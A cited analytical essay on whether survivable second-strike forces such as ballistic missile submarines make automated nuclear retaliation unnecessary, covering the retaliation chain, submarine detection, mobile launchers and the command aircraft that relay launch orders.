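# Do survivable second-strike forces make automated nuclear retaliation unnecessary?

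## Second strikes, nuclear command and the meaning of automated retaliation

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect ruinous retaliation. An attacker may try to prevent that retaliation with a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to strike back. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. To keep a second strike possible, states build survivable forces, which are weapons likely to escape destruction because they are hidden, mobile or protected. The best-known example is the SSBN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles and patrols hidden in the deep ocean.

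Some planners have also wanted a guarantee that the surviving weapons would be fired even if everyone authorized to order their use were dead or out of contact. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this purpose, and a few scholars have proposed a similar American "dead hand". Whether submarines make such a system unnecessary depends on what has to work after an enemy attack for retaliation to follow.

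Nuclear retaliation cannot undo the attack it answers, so its value lies in deterring that attack. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states that for a nuclear threat to work, the target must believe that the punishment will follow, or at least that the risk of it is unacceptably high. Deterrence can therefore work without certainty if the attacker takes the risk seriously. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) defines mutually assured destruction as the result when two rivals each recognise that either could inflict unacceptable damage after being attacked. Citing the strategist Thomas Schelling, it describes the balance as stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate by striking first. Each side then has little to gain from going first and need not fear waiting.

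The number of weapons a state owns before an attack is a poor guide to whether it can retaliate afterward. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made this argument when many Western writers thought a handful of hydrogen bombs on each side had made war absurd. One of them, the journalist Richard Rovere, had written that aggression would be folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that even if the ten bombers were dispersed to ten sites and sheltered well enough to withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. That figure depends on his assumptions about Soviet missiles, but his distinction between the ability to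 strike first and the ability to strike second does not, and deterring an attack requires the ability to strike second.

### The retaliation chain

Survival is only part of that capability. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear: stable and affordable operation in peacetime, survival of the attack, making and communicating the decision to retaliate, reaching enemy territory, getting through its defences, and destroying the target in spite of shelters or evacuation. Making a decision and communicating it are two separate problems, since a leader may survive with no working radio, and a working radio may have no leader behind it. If one separates them, and stops at the moment the weapons leave, what remains is the retaliation chain, the four things that must all work for a second strike:

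P(retaliation) = P(weapons survive) × P(decision is made) × P(order arrives) × P(order is executed)

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors and links used to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass on the order. In the American system, as Blair (2020) describes it in *Loose cannons*, the president chooses an option, and a war room, normally the Pentagon's, turns the choice into a short message with authentication and unlock codes. The crews of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles then check the codes and fire.

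The formula holds as written only if each term is conditional on the ones before it, because the chance of A and B together equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A. So P(order arrives) has to mean the chance that an order gets through to the surviving weapons after the attack, given that someone has made the decision. The peacetime chance is no substitute, because a single attack can damage several links at once, and an enemy with the warheads to hit missile silos may well have some to spare for the capital and the transmitters. Blair, who served as a missile launch officer in the 1970s, recalls that the war games of his day always assumed the command system would keep working during a nuclear war, so numbers taken from such exercises would not measure this probability.

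Because the terms are multiplied, the product cannot exceed the smallest one. A fleet that is almost sure to survive therefore does little to make retaliation likely if the order will almost surely never come. Improving one term also raises the product most when the others are high. Submarines raise the first term, survival. Automating retaliation is meant to raise the terms for the decision and the order, and in its most complete form the term for execution too, but it cannot help if the missiles have already been destroyed in their silos.

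Blair estimates that American submarines could endure for days, weeks or months after an enemy first strike, but that the command network would probably collapse within minutes, or hours at most. The estimate is open to dispute because he was a long-standing critic of American nuclear posture and the network's details are largely secret. But if it is even roughly right, the weakness is in the command network, which survivable submarines do not protect.

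Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of how likely retaliation is, so a secret arrangement might make retaliation nearly certain and still deter nobody. Publishing the arrangement is also risky. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers (2017) observe that too much detail about the delegation of launch authority helps an enemy work out how to defeat the system. Wohlstetter also warned against assuming that an attacker shares the defender's uncertainty, since the attacker knows its own missiles and chooses when to strike.

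### Launch on warning and ride-out

A state can also try to get around the first term altogether through launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. The alternative is ride-out, which means absorbing an attack before deciding how to respond.

Blair's reconstruction of the American procedure shows how little time launch on warning leaves. A satellite detects the hot plumes of Russian intercontinental missiles about a minute after launch. By the fourth minute, early-warning teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real. The president gets a briefing of about one minute at around the ninth minute, then has roughly six minutes to decide. The order goes out between minutes 18 and 20, the American land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes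 27 and 30. Missiles fired from submarines in their usual patrol areas would arrive in half the time. India and Pakistan would have even less time, and Clary, in *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, doubts that they could make a decision between warning and impact.

Silo-based missiles create time pressure because the enemy knows where the silos are and they cannot move. A missile that isn't launched before its silo is hit may never be launched. In the same timeline, American submarines begin firing only at minutes 35 to 40, after the attack has landed. Even then, if the enemy cannot find them, they can wait until the leadership knows who attacked, with what weapons, and whether there was an attack at all. A false alarm usually becomes clear when no explosions follow.

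In the standard theory, as Gottemoeller (2021) describes it in *The Standstill Conundrum*, silo missiles on high alert persuade each side that it could not get away with a disarming strike, and concealed forces are insurance in case it tries anyway. The United States relies mostly on submarines for this insurance, while Russia and China, as land powers, have relied more on mobile missiles, some of them hidden in the Russian taiga. The theory assumes that these forces will stay concealed, but Gottemoeller thinks better sensors and data analysis may make that impossible within 20 to 25 years. If that happens, the pressure to launch missiles before they are destroyed would apply to concealed forces as well as silos.

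A vulnerable command system can also be a reason to launch quickly. According to Blair, American planners devised the rapid launch procedure in the 1960s to get around a threat to the command system, and the threat to the silos followed soon after. A hidden force removes the need to launch missiles before they are destroyed, but leaders still have a reason to act quickly if they and their communications may not survive the first half-hour.

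### Always and never

Any cure for this runs into what the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always launch when ordered, and never without proper authorisation (Arceneaux and Feaver, *The Fulcrum of Fragility*). *The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) uses the terms positive and negative control. Positive control is the assurance that a president can order nuclear use in response to an attack. Negative control is the assurance that nobody can use the weapons without presidential authority and that no accident sets them off.

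The two requirements conflict because many measures that serve one weaken the other. A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer, but also a loyal one who never receives the code. Giving the code to more people makes retaliation more likely if the capital is destroyed, but also increases the number of people who could start a war. Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that civilians keep far tighter control over nuclear weapons than over any others, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma.

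Arceneaux and Feaver classify states by when leaders give the military the practical ability to fire nuclear weapons. Under delegative control, the military holds usable weapons even in peacetime. Under conditional control, leaders release them early in a crisis. Under assertive control, leaders withhold them until late, which guards well against unauthorised use but leaves the arsenal exposed to decapitation, an attack that kills or isolates the leaders who can order nuclear use. No state can withhold the ability to fire forever, because somebody in a submarine or a bunker must eventually fire the missile. Vipin Narang makes a similar argument in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), and distinguishes the ability to use a weapon from the authority to use it, as an officer may have one without the other.

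### From human control to automation

The arrangements at issue can be placed on one scale, according to where the last human decision falls.

| Arrangement | Who or what judges that an attack has happened | Where launch authority comes from | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central human control | The top leader, from sensor reports and advice | The leader's order, given for this attack | The leader's order, which crews then carry out |
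| Predelegation | A commander below the leader | The leader's instructions, given in advance | The commander's order, under the stated conditions |
| Semi-automatic system | Machinery | Machinery that leaders have switched on | The crew's choice to fire |
| Full automation | Machinery | Machinery that leaders have switched on | The choice to switch the system on |

Central human control does not depend on one person's survival. The American constitution and statute provide a line of succession from the president to the vice president and onwards, but Feaver and Geers doubt that it would move fast enough in a nuclear war, or that many of the people in it would be ready to manage one. Command could instead pass by devolution from the president to the defence secretary and then down through the senior officers, but this could produce several "presidents" at once if communications failed, returned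 and failed again.

Predelegation gives people below the top leader advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. A 1957 American instruction did this for situations in which there was clearly no time for a presidential decision. Predelegation costs little, and the president can take back control if communications return. But it works only if the commander already holds everything needed to issue a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that an unauthorised order from that commander would therefore look genuine to all subordinates.

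In a semi-automatic system, machinery checks for an attack and releases launch authority, and a human crew takes the last step. Most accounts describe Perimeter as a system of this kind. In the strict sense, "automated retaliation" refers only to a fully automated system, which, once switched on, can order or carry out a nuclear response without a further human decision. A system still fits this definition if an officer watches it and could halt it, because the launch goes ahead if the officer does nothing.

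In automated retaliation, no person has to judge, during the attack itself, whether to reply. Its characteristic danger is therefore the false trigger, in which the system activates when no nuclear attack has taken place. Automated retaliation is different from launch on warning, since an automated system can wait for detonations and a president can order a launch on a radar report. It is also only one possible use of automation in a nuclear force. Horowitz and colleagues note that early warning, command and control, and missile targeting already contain a good deal of automation in many countries, most of it simple if-then rules of a kind that long predates modern artificial intelligence.

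The claim under test is that survivable forces make automated retaliation unnecessary, because a state whose weapons will outlast a first strike can wait, establish what has happened and let a human decide. Blair and colleagues therefore propose a small submarine force with a resilient command network and no prompt launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, makes the milder prediction that states confident in their second-strike capability will be less inclined to automate in dangerous ways.

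The counterclaim is that surviving weapons are useless without an order, and that a strike on the leadership, very fast missiles or a cyberattack could prevent one from being given or received. On this view, automation would secure the command links that submarines do not protect, and an attacker could no longer hope to win by killing a few people in the capital. Schwartz and Horowitz set out a version of this argument that focuses on weapons that shorten the time for a response, though they regard automated launch as extremely dangerous.

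## Whether missile submarines and mobile launchers survive a first strike

Supporters of both positions assume that some weapons will be left to fire after a first strike. American submarines at sea would very probably survive one today. Survival is less certain for Russian and Chinese submarines, which are easier to detect, and for British and French submarines, because each country keeps only about one on patrol.

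### How submarines hide and how navies hunt them

A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) is hard to find even though it is close to 170 metres long and 13 metres across (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). Radar and light hardly penetrate seawater, so hunters rely mostly on sound. Designers therefore isolate the machinery from the outer hull and make the propeller as quiet as they can. On patrol, the crew keeps the boat slow and deep, which also weakens the traces it leaves at the surface.

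Passive sonar uses underwater microphones and emits no sound. A very quiet attack submarine can use it to find the direction of a noisier missile submarine, manoeuvre to fix its position, and trail it. Stefanick considers this the most immediate threat to a missile submarine, but passive sonar's range seems to be shrinking as submarines get quieter. In 2009 two missile submarines, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic.

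Navies also track submarines with microphones fixed to the seabed. The United States built such a network, called SOSUS, during the Cold War. Geography helped, because Soviet boats had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American boats face no such bottleneck, since both coasts open directly onto deep ocean. Cote (2019) calls undersea geography destiny "to some degree". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike (80,000 Hours podcast, 2026). China is now building its own network across the western Pacific. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes it as five layers of sensors running from the seabed to space.

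Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. It has become more important as submarines have become quieter. But the pulse carries much further than the useful echo, so a missile submarine usually detects the sonar before being detected and can move away. Coatings on the hull absorb part of the pulse, and a submarine can in principle emit a matching sound that cancels some of the echo.

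A moving submarine also leaves a wake, disturbs the temperature of the water around it and distorts the earth's magnetic field. The magnetic and electric effects are detectable only at close range. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the changes a wake makes to the sea surface, but Stefanick finds no available evidence that such sensors can reliably search the open ocean for a deep, slow SSBN. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* gives a more worrying assessment, describing these methods as the most likely way to overcome modern quieting.

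Since all these signals are faint, much of the current concern is about combining them. A computer might detect a submarine that no single sensor could confirm by matching a weak sound from a seabed array with a magnetic reading from an aircraft and a possible wake in a radar image. Underwater drones could add more readings. This works best when the sensors' errors have different causes, and adding sensors helps little if rough weather degrades all of them at once.

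Russia and China make up for their geography by keeping SSBNs close to home, in defended waters that naval planners call bastions. Stefanick places the Russian ones mainly in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and the Chinese ones in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. Attack submarines, ships, aircraft and mines can threaten any hunter that enters. In 1986 the United States said openly that it would enter the Soviet bastions in a war, but its attack submarine fleet shrank from 96 in 1985 to about 50 by 2022, and those submarines have many other jobs. A conventional war could still put SSBNs at risk even if no one decided to attack them, because a navy hunting attack submarines in a bastion may find a missile submarine instead.

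### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

Suppose a satellite sees an SSBN leave port and the boat dives at a known point. If it moves at 5 knots, or 5 nautical miles an hour, then after t hours it lies somewhere within a circle of area

A = π × (5t)²

After one day the radius is 120 nautical miles and the area to search is about 45,000 square nautical miles, slightly more than England and Wales combined. After three days the radius is 360 nautical miles and the area is about 407,000 square nautical miles, nine times as large, because the area grows with the square of the time.

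The circle overstates the area to search if land or shallow water confines the submarine or if the searchers know its habits, and understates it if the captain accepts more noise and goes faster. But it gives a fair idea of the work involved. Real detection ranges are secret, but a searcher that moved at 10 knots and detected any submarine within an assumed 5 nautical miles would sweep 100 square nautical miles an hour. At the end of the first day, the circle is growing by nearly 3,800 square nautical miles an hour, so a navy would need about 38 such searchers just to keep pace with its growth.

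The boat's movement causes a second difficulty. As Stefanick explains, a searcher with a perfect short-range sensor can find a stationary target for certain by covering the area in parallel strips, the way one mows a lawn. A moving target may slip into a strip that the searcher has already covered. The standard formula for a random search is

P(found) = 1 − e^(−S/A)

where S is the total area swept and A is the area in which the boat may be. Sweeping an area equal to A finds the boat 63% of the time. Getting to 95% takes three times as much sweeping, and no amount reaches 100%.

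Both calculations assume that the sensor never reports noise as a submarine. A search system makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target, and nearly all the sounds are not. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000, it produces 240 false reports a day, while the enemy may have fewer than ten submarines at sea. Operators can make the system stricter, but then it misses more of the faint signals from real submarines. Longer arrays and longer listening times improve this trade-off only up to a point, because sound waves lose their regular pattern as they travel through moving water of varying temperature.

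That limit may shift. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming seas will change how sound travels and therefore how well submarines can hide. The defender can also make submarines harder to find by jamming sensors or sending out decoys. Winter-Levy gives the simple example of playing a recording of a submarine through a powerful underwater loudspeaker.

### From one boat to a fleet

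An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to find and sink every missile submarine at sea. If each has a 50% chance of being sunk, independently of the others, the chance of losing all n submarines is 0.5ⁿ. That is 50% for a state with one submarine on patrol and about 6% for a state with four.

To have a 99% chance of sinking all four boats, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.75% against each one, assuming the outcomes are independent. The attacks would also have to come at nearly the same time, since the first loss could warn the rest of the fleet and its government. A surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. That is a maximum rather than a normal load, but a small fraction of it would do too much damage for the attacker to claim victory.

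Fleet sizes are fairly well known. Navies do not publish patrol schedules, though, so the at-sea figures below for the United States, Russia, China and India are rough outside estimates. The British and French figures come from *Minimum Deterrence*, a 2014 report that the Pentagon later released.

| State | Missile submarines | Usually at sea |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | About 8 to 10 |
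| Russia | 11 in Stefanick's count, based on 2023 figures | A few at most |
| Britain | 4 | 1 |
| France | 4 | 1 |
| China | About 6 | Probably 1, at times more |
| India | At least 2 | No known continuous patrol |

*Minimum Deterrence* also notes that at least two of the 14 American boats are normally in overhaul, so no more than 12 could go to sea. The navy plans to replace the 14 with 12 new ones, and the first should enter service in 2031. Russia has been replacing its Cold War boats and plans ten of the newer Borei class. Blue Depths' *Tracking the Untrackable?* identifies India's second boat as the INS Arighaat. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) regards China's current undersea build-up as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War.

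Submarines in port add little to a second strike after a surprise attack, because they sit at a few known bases and Stefanick assumes that satellites can see them. The United States has only two such bases, one on each coast. With some days of warning, a navy can send more submarines to sea, so a fleet is safer in a long crisis than in normal times. Sending them all out at once is risky, however, because an opponent may see it as preparation for an attack.

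The 6% figure holds only if the boats' fates are independent, and one breakthrough in detection would end that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the enemy has secretly built a sensor that lets it sink any given boat 95% of the time, and that without the sensor it succeeds only 5% of the time. Each boat still faces a 50% risk overall. But the chance of losing all four is now

0.5 × 0.95⁴ + 0.5 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.41

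or about 41%. With ten boats the chance of losing them all is still about 30%, where independent boats would give 0.1%. Building more submarines is a good defence against bad luck and a poor one against a discovery that exposes the whole class.

A submarine force can also fail because its warheads share a defect. *Minimum Deterrence* reports that in the early 1960s technicians found unexpected corrosion in the arming mechanism of the W47 warheads carried by Polaris submarine missiles. The affected warheads would have been duds, and the United States had to rebuild the whole stockpile. It later had to do the same with the W68 warhead on the Poseidon missile because the explosive inside had broken down. A fleet with defective warheads could survive a first strike and still fail to retaliate. This is a reason to keep more than one kind of weapon even if nobody ever learns to track submarines.

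### Silos and mobile launchers

Silos cannot be hidden, but destroying them takes many warheads. A 2014 RAND study cited in *Minimum Deterrence* found that Russia would have to aim two warheads at each American silo and launch control centre for about a 90% chance of damaging it. The attack would take more than 900 warheads, and about 50 missiles would survive. If better accuracy raised the chance of damage to 99%, only about five would survive.

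Russia and China carry their mobile missiles on large trucks. The United States developed a mobile missile in the 1980s, but President George H. W. Bush cancelled it in 1992, and Winter-Levy thinks Americans would not accept nuclear weapons being driven past their homes. As with a submarine, the area where a truck might be grows with the time since it was last seen, but an attacker can fire at that whole area if it is small enough. Suppose a launcher can move at 40 kilometres an hour and an attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If a satellite sees the launcher at the moment of firing, the launcher can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that spot at impact, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the satellite last saw it three hours before firing, the radius is 140 kilometres and the area about 61,600 square kilometres, far too much to cover with warheads.

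These areas are much smaller in practice because the trucks need roads and cannot drive everywhere, but the comparison between the two cases still shows the effect of frequent observation. According to *The Standstill Conundrum*, commercial satellite networks can already revisit the same spot several times a day, and some of their sensors can produce images at night and through cloud. Searching all the images used to be the hard part, but software that recognises a particular truck is well suited to this task.

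The defender has cheap countermeasures. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, dummy launchers, and short moves between tunnels or bridges at night or under cloud. The defender could also attack the satellites in a war. Driving the launchers faster helps too, because doubling their speed quadruples the area they could reach in a given time. Mobile missiles therefore remain much harder to destroy than the same number of silos. But their concealment is eroding sooner than that of submarines, because satellites already monitor the land and nothing comparable yet exists for the deep ocean.

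### The case that hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) is the best-known statement of the worry that these forces might not survive a first strike. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. According to Lieber's summary, more accurate weapons have made hardening silos and other sites less effective, and a revolution in remote sensing has made concealment less effective. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its ability to disarm opponents and avoid cutting its arsenal.

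The argument is strong for silos, as their sensitivity to missile accuracy suggests, and plausible for mobile launchers. Critics have challenged it most on submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for thinking the American SSBN force is becoming vulnerable. If they are right, the "new era" would apply mainly to states with small or land-based arsenals, and the United States could still count on a second strike.

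Gottemoeller's forecast of lost concealment includes American submarines. She had long doubted that anyone could make the seas transparent, but writes that progress in quantum sensing, which uses the behaviour of atoms and particles to measure very small effects, has made her less sure. She also expects the major powers to lose concealment at roughly the same time, because they are all competing for the same technology. Once they reach what she calls "transparency parity", building another missile would gain a state little, since it would be as exposed as the old ones. She thinks equal vulnerability might even be stabilising, but that the years before it, when only one side can find the other's forces, would be risky. She presents her argument about submarines as conjecture and does not claim that a quantum sensor has found one at a useful distance.

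*Minimum Deterrence* makes a more cautious argument that does not depend on any particular sensor. It opposes proposals to move nearly all American warheads onto eight to twelve submarines. The replacement submarines are expected to serve until about 2080, and nobody can know how easy they will be to detect by then. Concentrating the arsenal would also give rivals a strong reason to spend money on finding them. If the United States had only ten submarines and ten bombers, an enemy that could sink the submarines at sea might need just six warheads to destroy the remaining bases.

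That is a good reason to keep alternatives, but it gives little reason to expect a breakthrough. The report's evidence that one might come is mostly historical analogy, using examples such as aircraft carriers and the atomic bomb, which each took two decades or less to develop. It concedes that there is some basis for confidence in the near term. A Cato Institute paper that it criticises pointed out that people have been warning since the 1960s that American submarines are vulnerable, and that the United States would probably see a new threat coming in time to adjust. Senior naval officers seem less sure that there would be enough notice. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the US Navy, wrote in 2012 that growing computing power would make stealth increasingly hard to maintain above and below the water.

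Stefanick's main reply is that better sensors also help the side that is hiding. A navy can install microphones, drones and mines near its own coast more cheaply than an enemy can maintain them thousands of miles from home, and use them to spot an attack submarine that tries to follow its boats out of port. He therefore expects protection to improve faster than the threat, and SSBNs to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. The argument fits Russian and Chinese bastions best. American boats depend more on distance and silence, but they too are safer if the navy can detect attack submarines near their base.

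### What artificial intelligence adds, and what anyone has measured

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), the most direct recent study, examines the technologies that appear most often in this debate, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. It finds that only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals offers a real improvement in detection. Sanchez considers that improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to ballistic missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Better processing can detect somewhat fainter sounds in the noise, but only if those sounds reach the microphone.

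Others expect much more. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a forecast for the 2050s, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) warned that the task of countering new detection methods "may be insuperable". Members of the team explain in Defence Connect that they used software from the intelligence field to turn expert judgements into probabilities, and that it suits problems where the data are poor or even speculative. The results therefore represent what the experts believed rather than measurements of detection.

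AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) says a change could come as early as the mid-2030s if AI speeds up military research and one side gets far ahead. The main difference from Stefanick is that he assumes the great powers' sensors will improve more or less in parallel, which gives each time to respond. A sudden large lead would break that assumption, and Lalwani grants that very rapid AI progress could change the outlook for these forces. She and Winter-Levy still doubt that a lead would be enough, partly because netting and decoys do not require advanced technology. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) cites the analyst Edward Geist's more cautious view that AI may help deception more than detection.

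An attacker also could not rehearse sinking an entire enemy fleet at once, though it might test its sensors on its own submarines. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon would simply believe it. Even a small doubt should matter a great deal when the survival of several cities is at stake.

The firmest evidence on submarine detection is about the past. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines, and modern submarines have collided. There is much less public evidence on how noisy current submarines are. A 2009 US naval intelligence assessment ranked China's Jin-class missile submarine as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines, which were about as detectable as the American Los Angeles class. A Chinese source had put the Jin on a par with the Los Angeles class. These cannot both be right, and China has improved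 the design since. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began. Claims that AI, quantum sensors and ocean-wide drone networks will expose submarines are projections, as are claims that submarines will stay hidden for the next 20 years. The reassuring claims have an advantage because they rest on known properties of sound and noise, while the alarming ones depend on technology not yet shown in public.

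John Shanahan, a retired American general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI systems able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed may behave just as dangerously as if they were.

Automated retaliation is a poor remedy for the risk that submarines will be sunk in a first strike, because it cannot replace the ones already lost. To use threatened missiles before they were destroyed, an automated system would have to launch them on warning of an attack, and the government would lose the extra time to decide that submarines provide.

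If a state has one boat on patrol and a 50% risk of losing it, a second boat at sea with the same, independent risk would raise the chance that at least one survives from 50% to 75%. Automation would leave that chance at 50% and could at best guarantee that a launch order is given, received and carried out. It would therefore raise the chance of retaliation more than a second boat only if the chance of all three was otherwise below two-thirds. A second boat on patrol would cost far more than automation, since Britain needs a fleet of four to keep one at sea.

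## How a launch order can outlast the loss of the leadership

A submarine that survives a first strike cannot retaliate until its crew receives an order from someone entitled to give it. In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), military advisers may counsel him but must then transmit and carry out his order. A crew in the deep ocean cannot see the attack and has no authority to launch on a guess about what the president would have wanted. It also needs the unlock codes that come with the order.

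### From the president to the crew

To order a nuclear launch, the president must first prove his identity to the Pentagon war room with the Gold Codes. Different codes make a launch order valid, and Blair points out that the president does not have them. The military has always held them, at several command posts. An attack that killed the president would therefore remove the person entitled to give the order but leave a number of officers able to send a valid one.

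Officials would then have to establish that the president was dead or out of reach, find the next person in line and connect that person to a working command post. A 1964 plan suggests how easily this could go wrong. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes that a White House aide took that March, when President Lyndon Johnson met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. According to the notes, if commanders could not reach the president, the vice president would take charge, followed by Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. But the vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson became president after John F. Kennedy's assassination, and the next in line by law was the Speaker of the House. After an attack on Washington, McNamara and the Speaker could each have believed that the decision was theirs.

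The launch crews would have had no way to tell who had made the decision, because a crew can check only that a message is genuine. In 1973 Blair's own launch crew in Montana received an order to get ready to fire. President Richard Nixon had gone to bed, and a small group that included Henry Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had put American nuclear forces on alert without him. This was an alert and not a launch order, but crews are equally unable to tell who is behind a launch order.

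If the Pentagon were destroyed, its role would formally pass to an alternate war room near Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, and then to the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 used as a flying command centre. Blair expects that Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces near Omaha, would take over in practice, because it is always on high alert and better equipped. The ground sites are fixed and well known, so an attacker targeting the command system would be unlikely to spare them. More command posts also create more opportunities for error. Blair knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

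By some estimates the American command network contains about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports. Few of them can reach a submerged submarine, because seawater absorbs radio waves. A signal falls to about 37% of its strength over a distance called the skin depth, which in seawater is roughly

δ ≈ 250 / √f metres

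where f is the frequency in hertz. At the 100 megahertz of an FM music station, that distance is 2.5 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz, in the very-low-frequency band, it is about 1.8 metres. An antenna 10 metres down then receives about 0.35% of the signal strength just below the surface, which is enough if the transmitter is powerful. The boat itself can stay deeper if it trails a wire or a buoy that floats higher up.

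Very low frequencies carry little information, which matters less here because the launch order is only about half the length of a tweet. They also need enormous antennas, since a 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long. Shore stations string theirs between masts hundreds of metres high, and nobody can hide or harden a structure like that.

The US Navy therefore keeps aircraft that can do the same job, a mission called TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"). The current aircraft, the E-6B Mercury, reels out an antenna five miles long (Trevithick 2026, *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*), or about half a wavelength at 20 kilohertz. It can receive an order on almost any radio band, including by satellite, and rebroadcast it to submarines. An aircraft in flight is much harder to hit than a mast, but it has to take off before the warheads land, and it needs fuel. The equipment can also fail.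 Blair, who once worked in support of an earlier airborne command post, recalls that its trailing antenna tended to jam as it unwound.

The submarine's crew checks the codes in the message against codes it already holds. If they match, the boat rises to about 150 feet, spins up the gyroscopes that guide its missiles, and can then fire a missile every 15 seconds. If part of the message is missing, the crew cannot easily ask for it again, because transmitting might reveal where the boat is. So the senders have to keep repeating the order by every route they have, without knowing whether anyone has heard it.

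### The ageing aircraft

The E-6Bs also fly a mission called Looking Glass, passing orders to bombers and silo-based missiles. TWZ's *Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center* describe the plans to replace the E-6Bs and E-4Bs.

| Task | Aircraft in service | Planned replacement | State in summer 2026 |
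|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying orders to submarines | 16 E-6Bs | 31 E-130Js, converted from C-130J transports | Production decision due April 2029; operational testing no earlier than June 2033 |
| Looking Glass | The same E-6Bs | Undecided | The Air Force is at an early stage and may use the E-4C |
| Flying command centre for national leaders | 4 E-4Bs, usable until about 2033 | E-4C, converted from newer Boeing 747s | Test flights since August 2025; deliveries through 2036 |

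The U.S. Navy's $3.5 billion contract with Northrop Grumman for the E-130J includes a new very-low-frequency radio system, and the Air Force is replacing the low-frequency transmitters on the E-4B. The Pentagon estimates the E-130J's cost at $732.8 million per aircraft, including development, so 31 would cost about $22.7 billion.

A Pentagon report of April 2026 described the E-130J as on track. In July the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the production decision had slipped by about a year, partly because contractors had to make the equipment lighter to fit a smaller airframe. The programme office still said the E-130J was on track but, according to Trevithick, gave the auditors no documents to support this. The auditors' account is more convincing, and further delay would not be surprising, since GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual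 Assessment* (2026) found that major defence programmes now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

The head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, has said he is fully confident that the existing aircraft can keep flying until their replacements arrive. The Navy plans to retire E-6Bs only as E-130Js enter service, which should prevent a gap but keeps old aircraft flying longer. The E-4B schedule looks tighter, since the Air Force expects the last replacements about three years after the present airframes wear out.

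The navy is also returning to the C-130, which TWZ reports will be slower than the E-6B and will not fly as high, so it will take longer to reach its station, though it can use small or rough airfields that an E-6B cannot. Speed off the ground matters most for launch on warning, but the ability to land somewhere and refuel may matter more to a government that means to ride out the attack and give the order a day or two later.

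### The British letters

Britain can retaliate without a surviving transmitter because each submarine carries the prime minister's decision. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), every new prime minister receives a briefing on the destructive power of the Trident missile and then handwrites four identical letters, one for each submarine. Forces News reports that each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. If the prime minister leaves office without a nuclear war, the letters are destroyed unopened.

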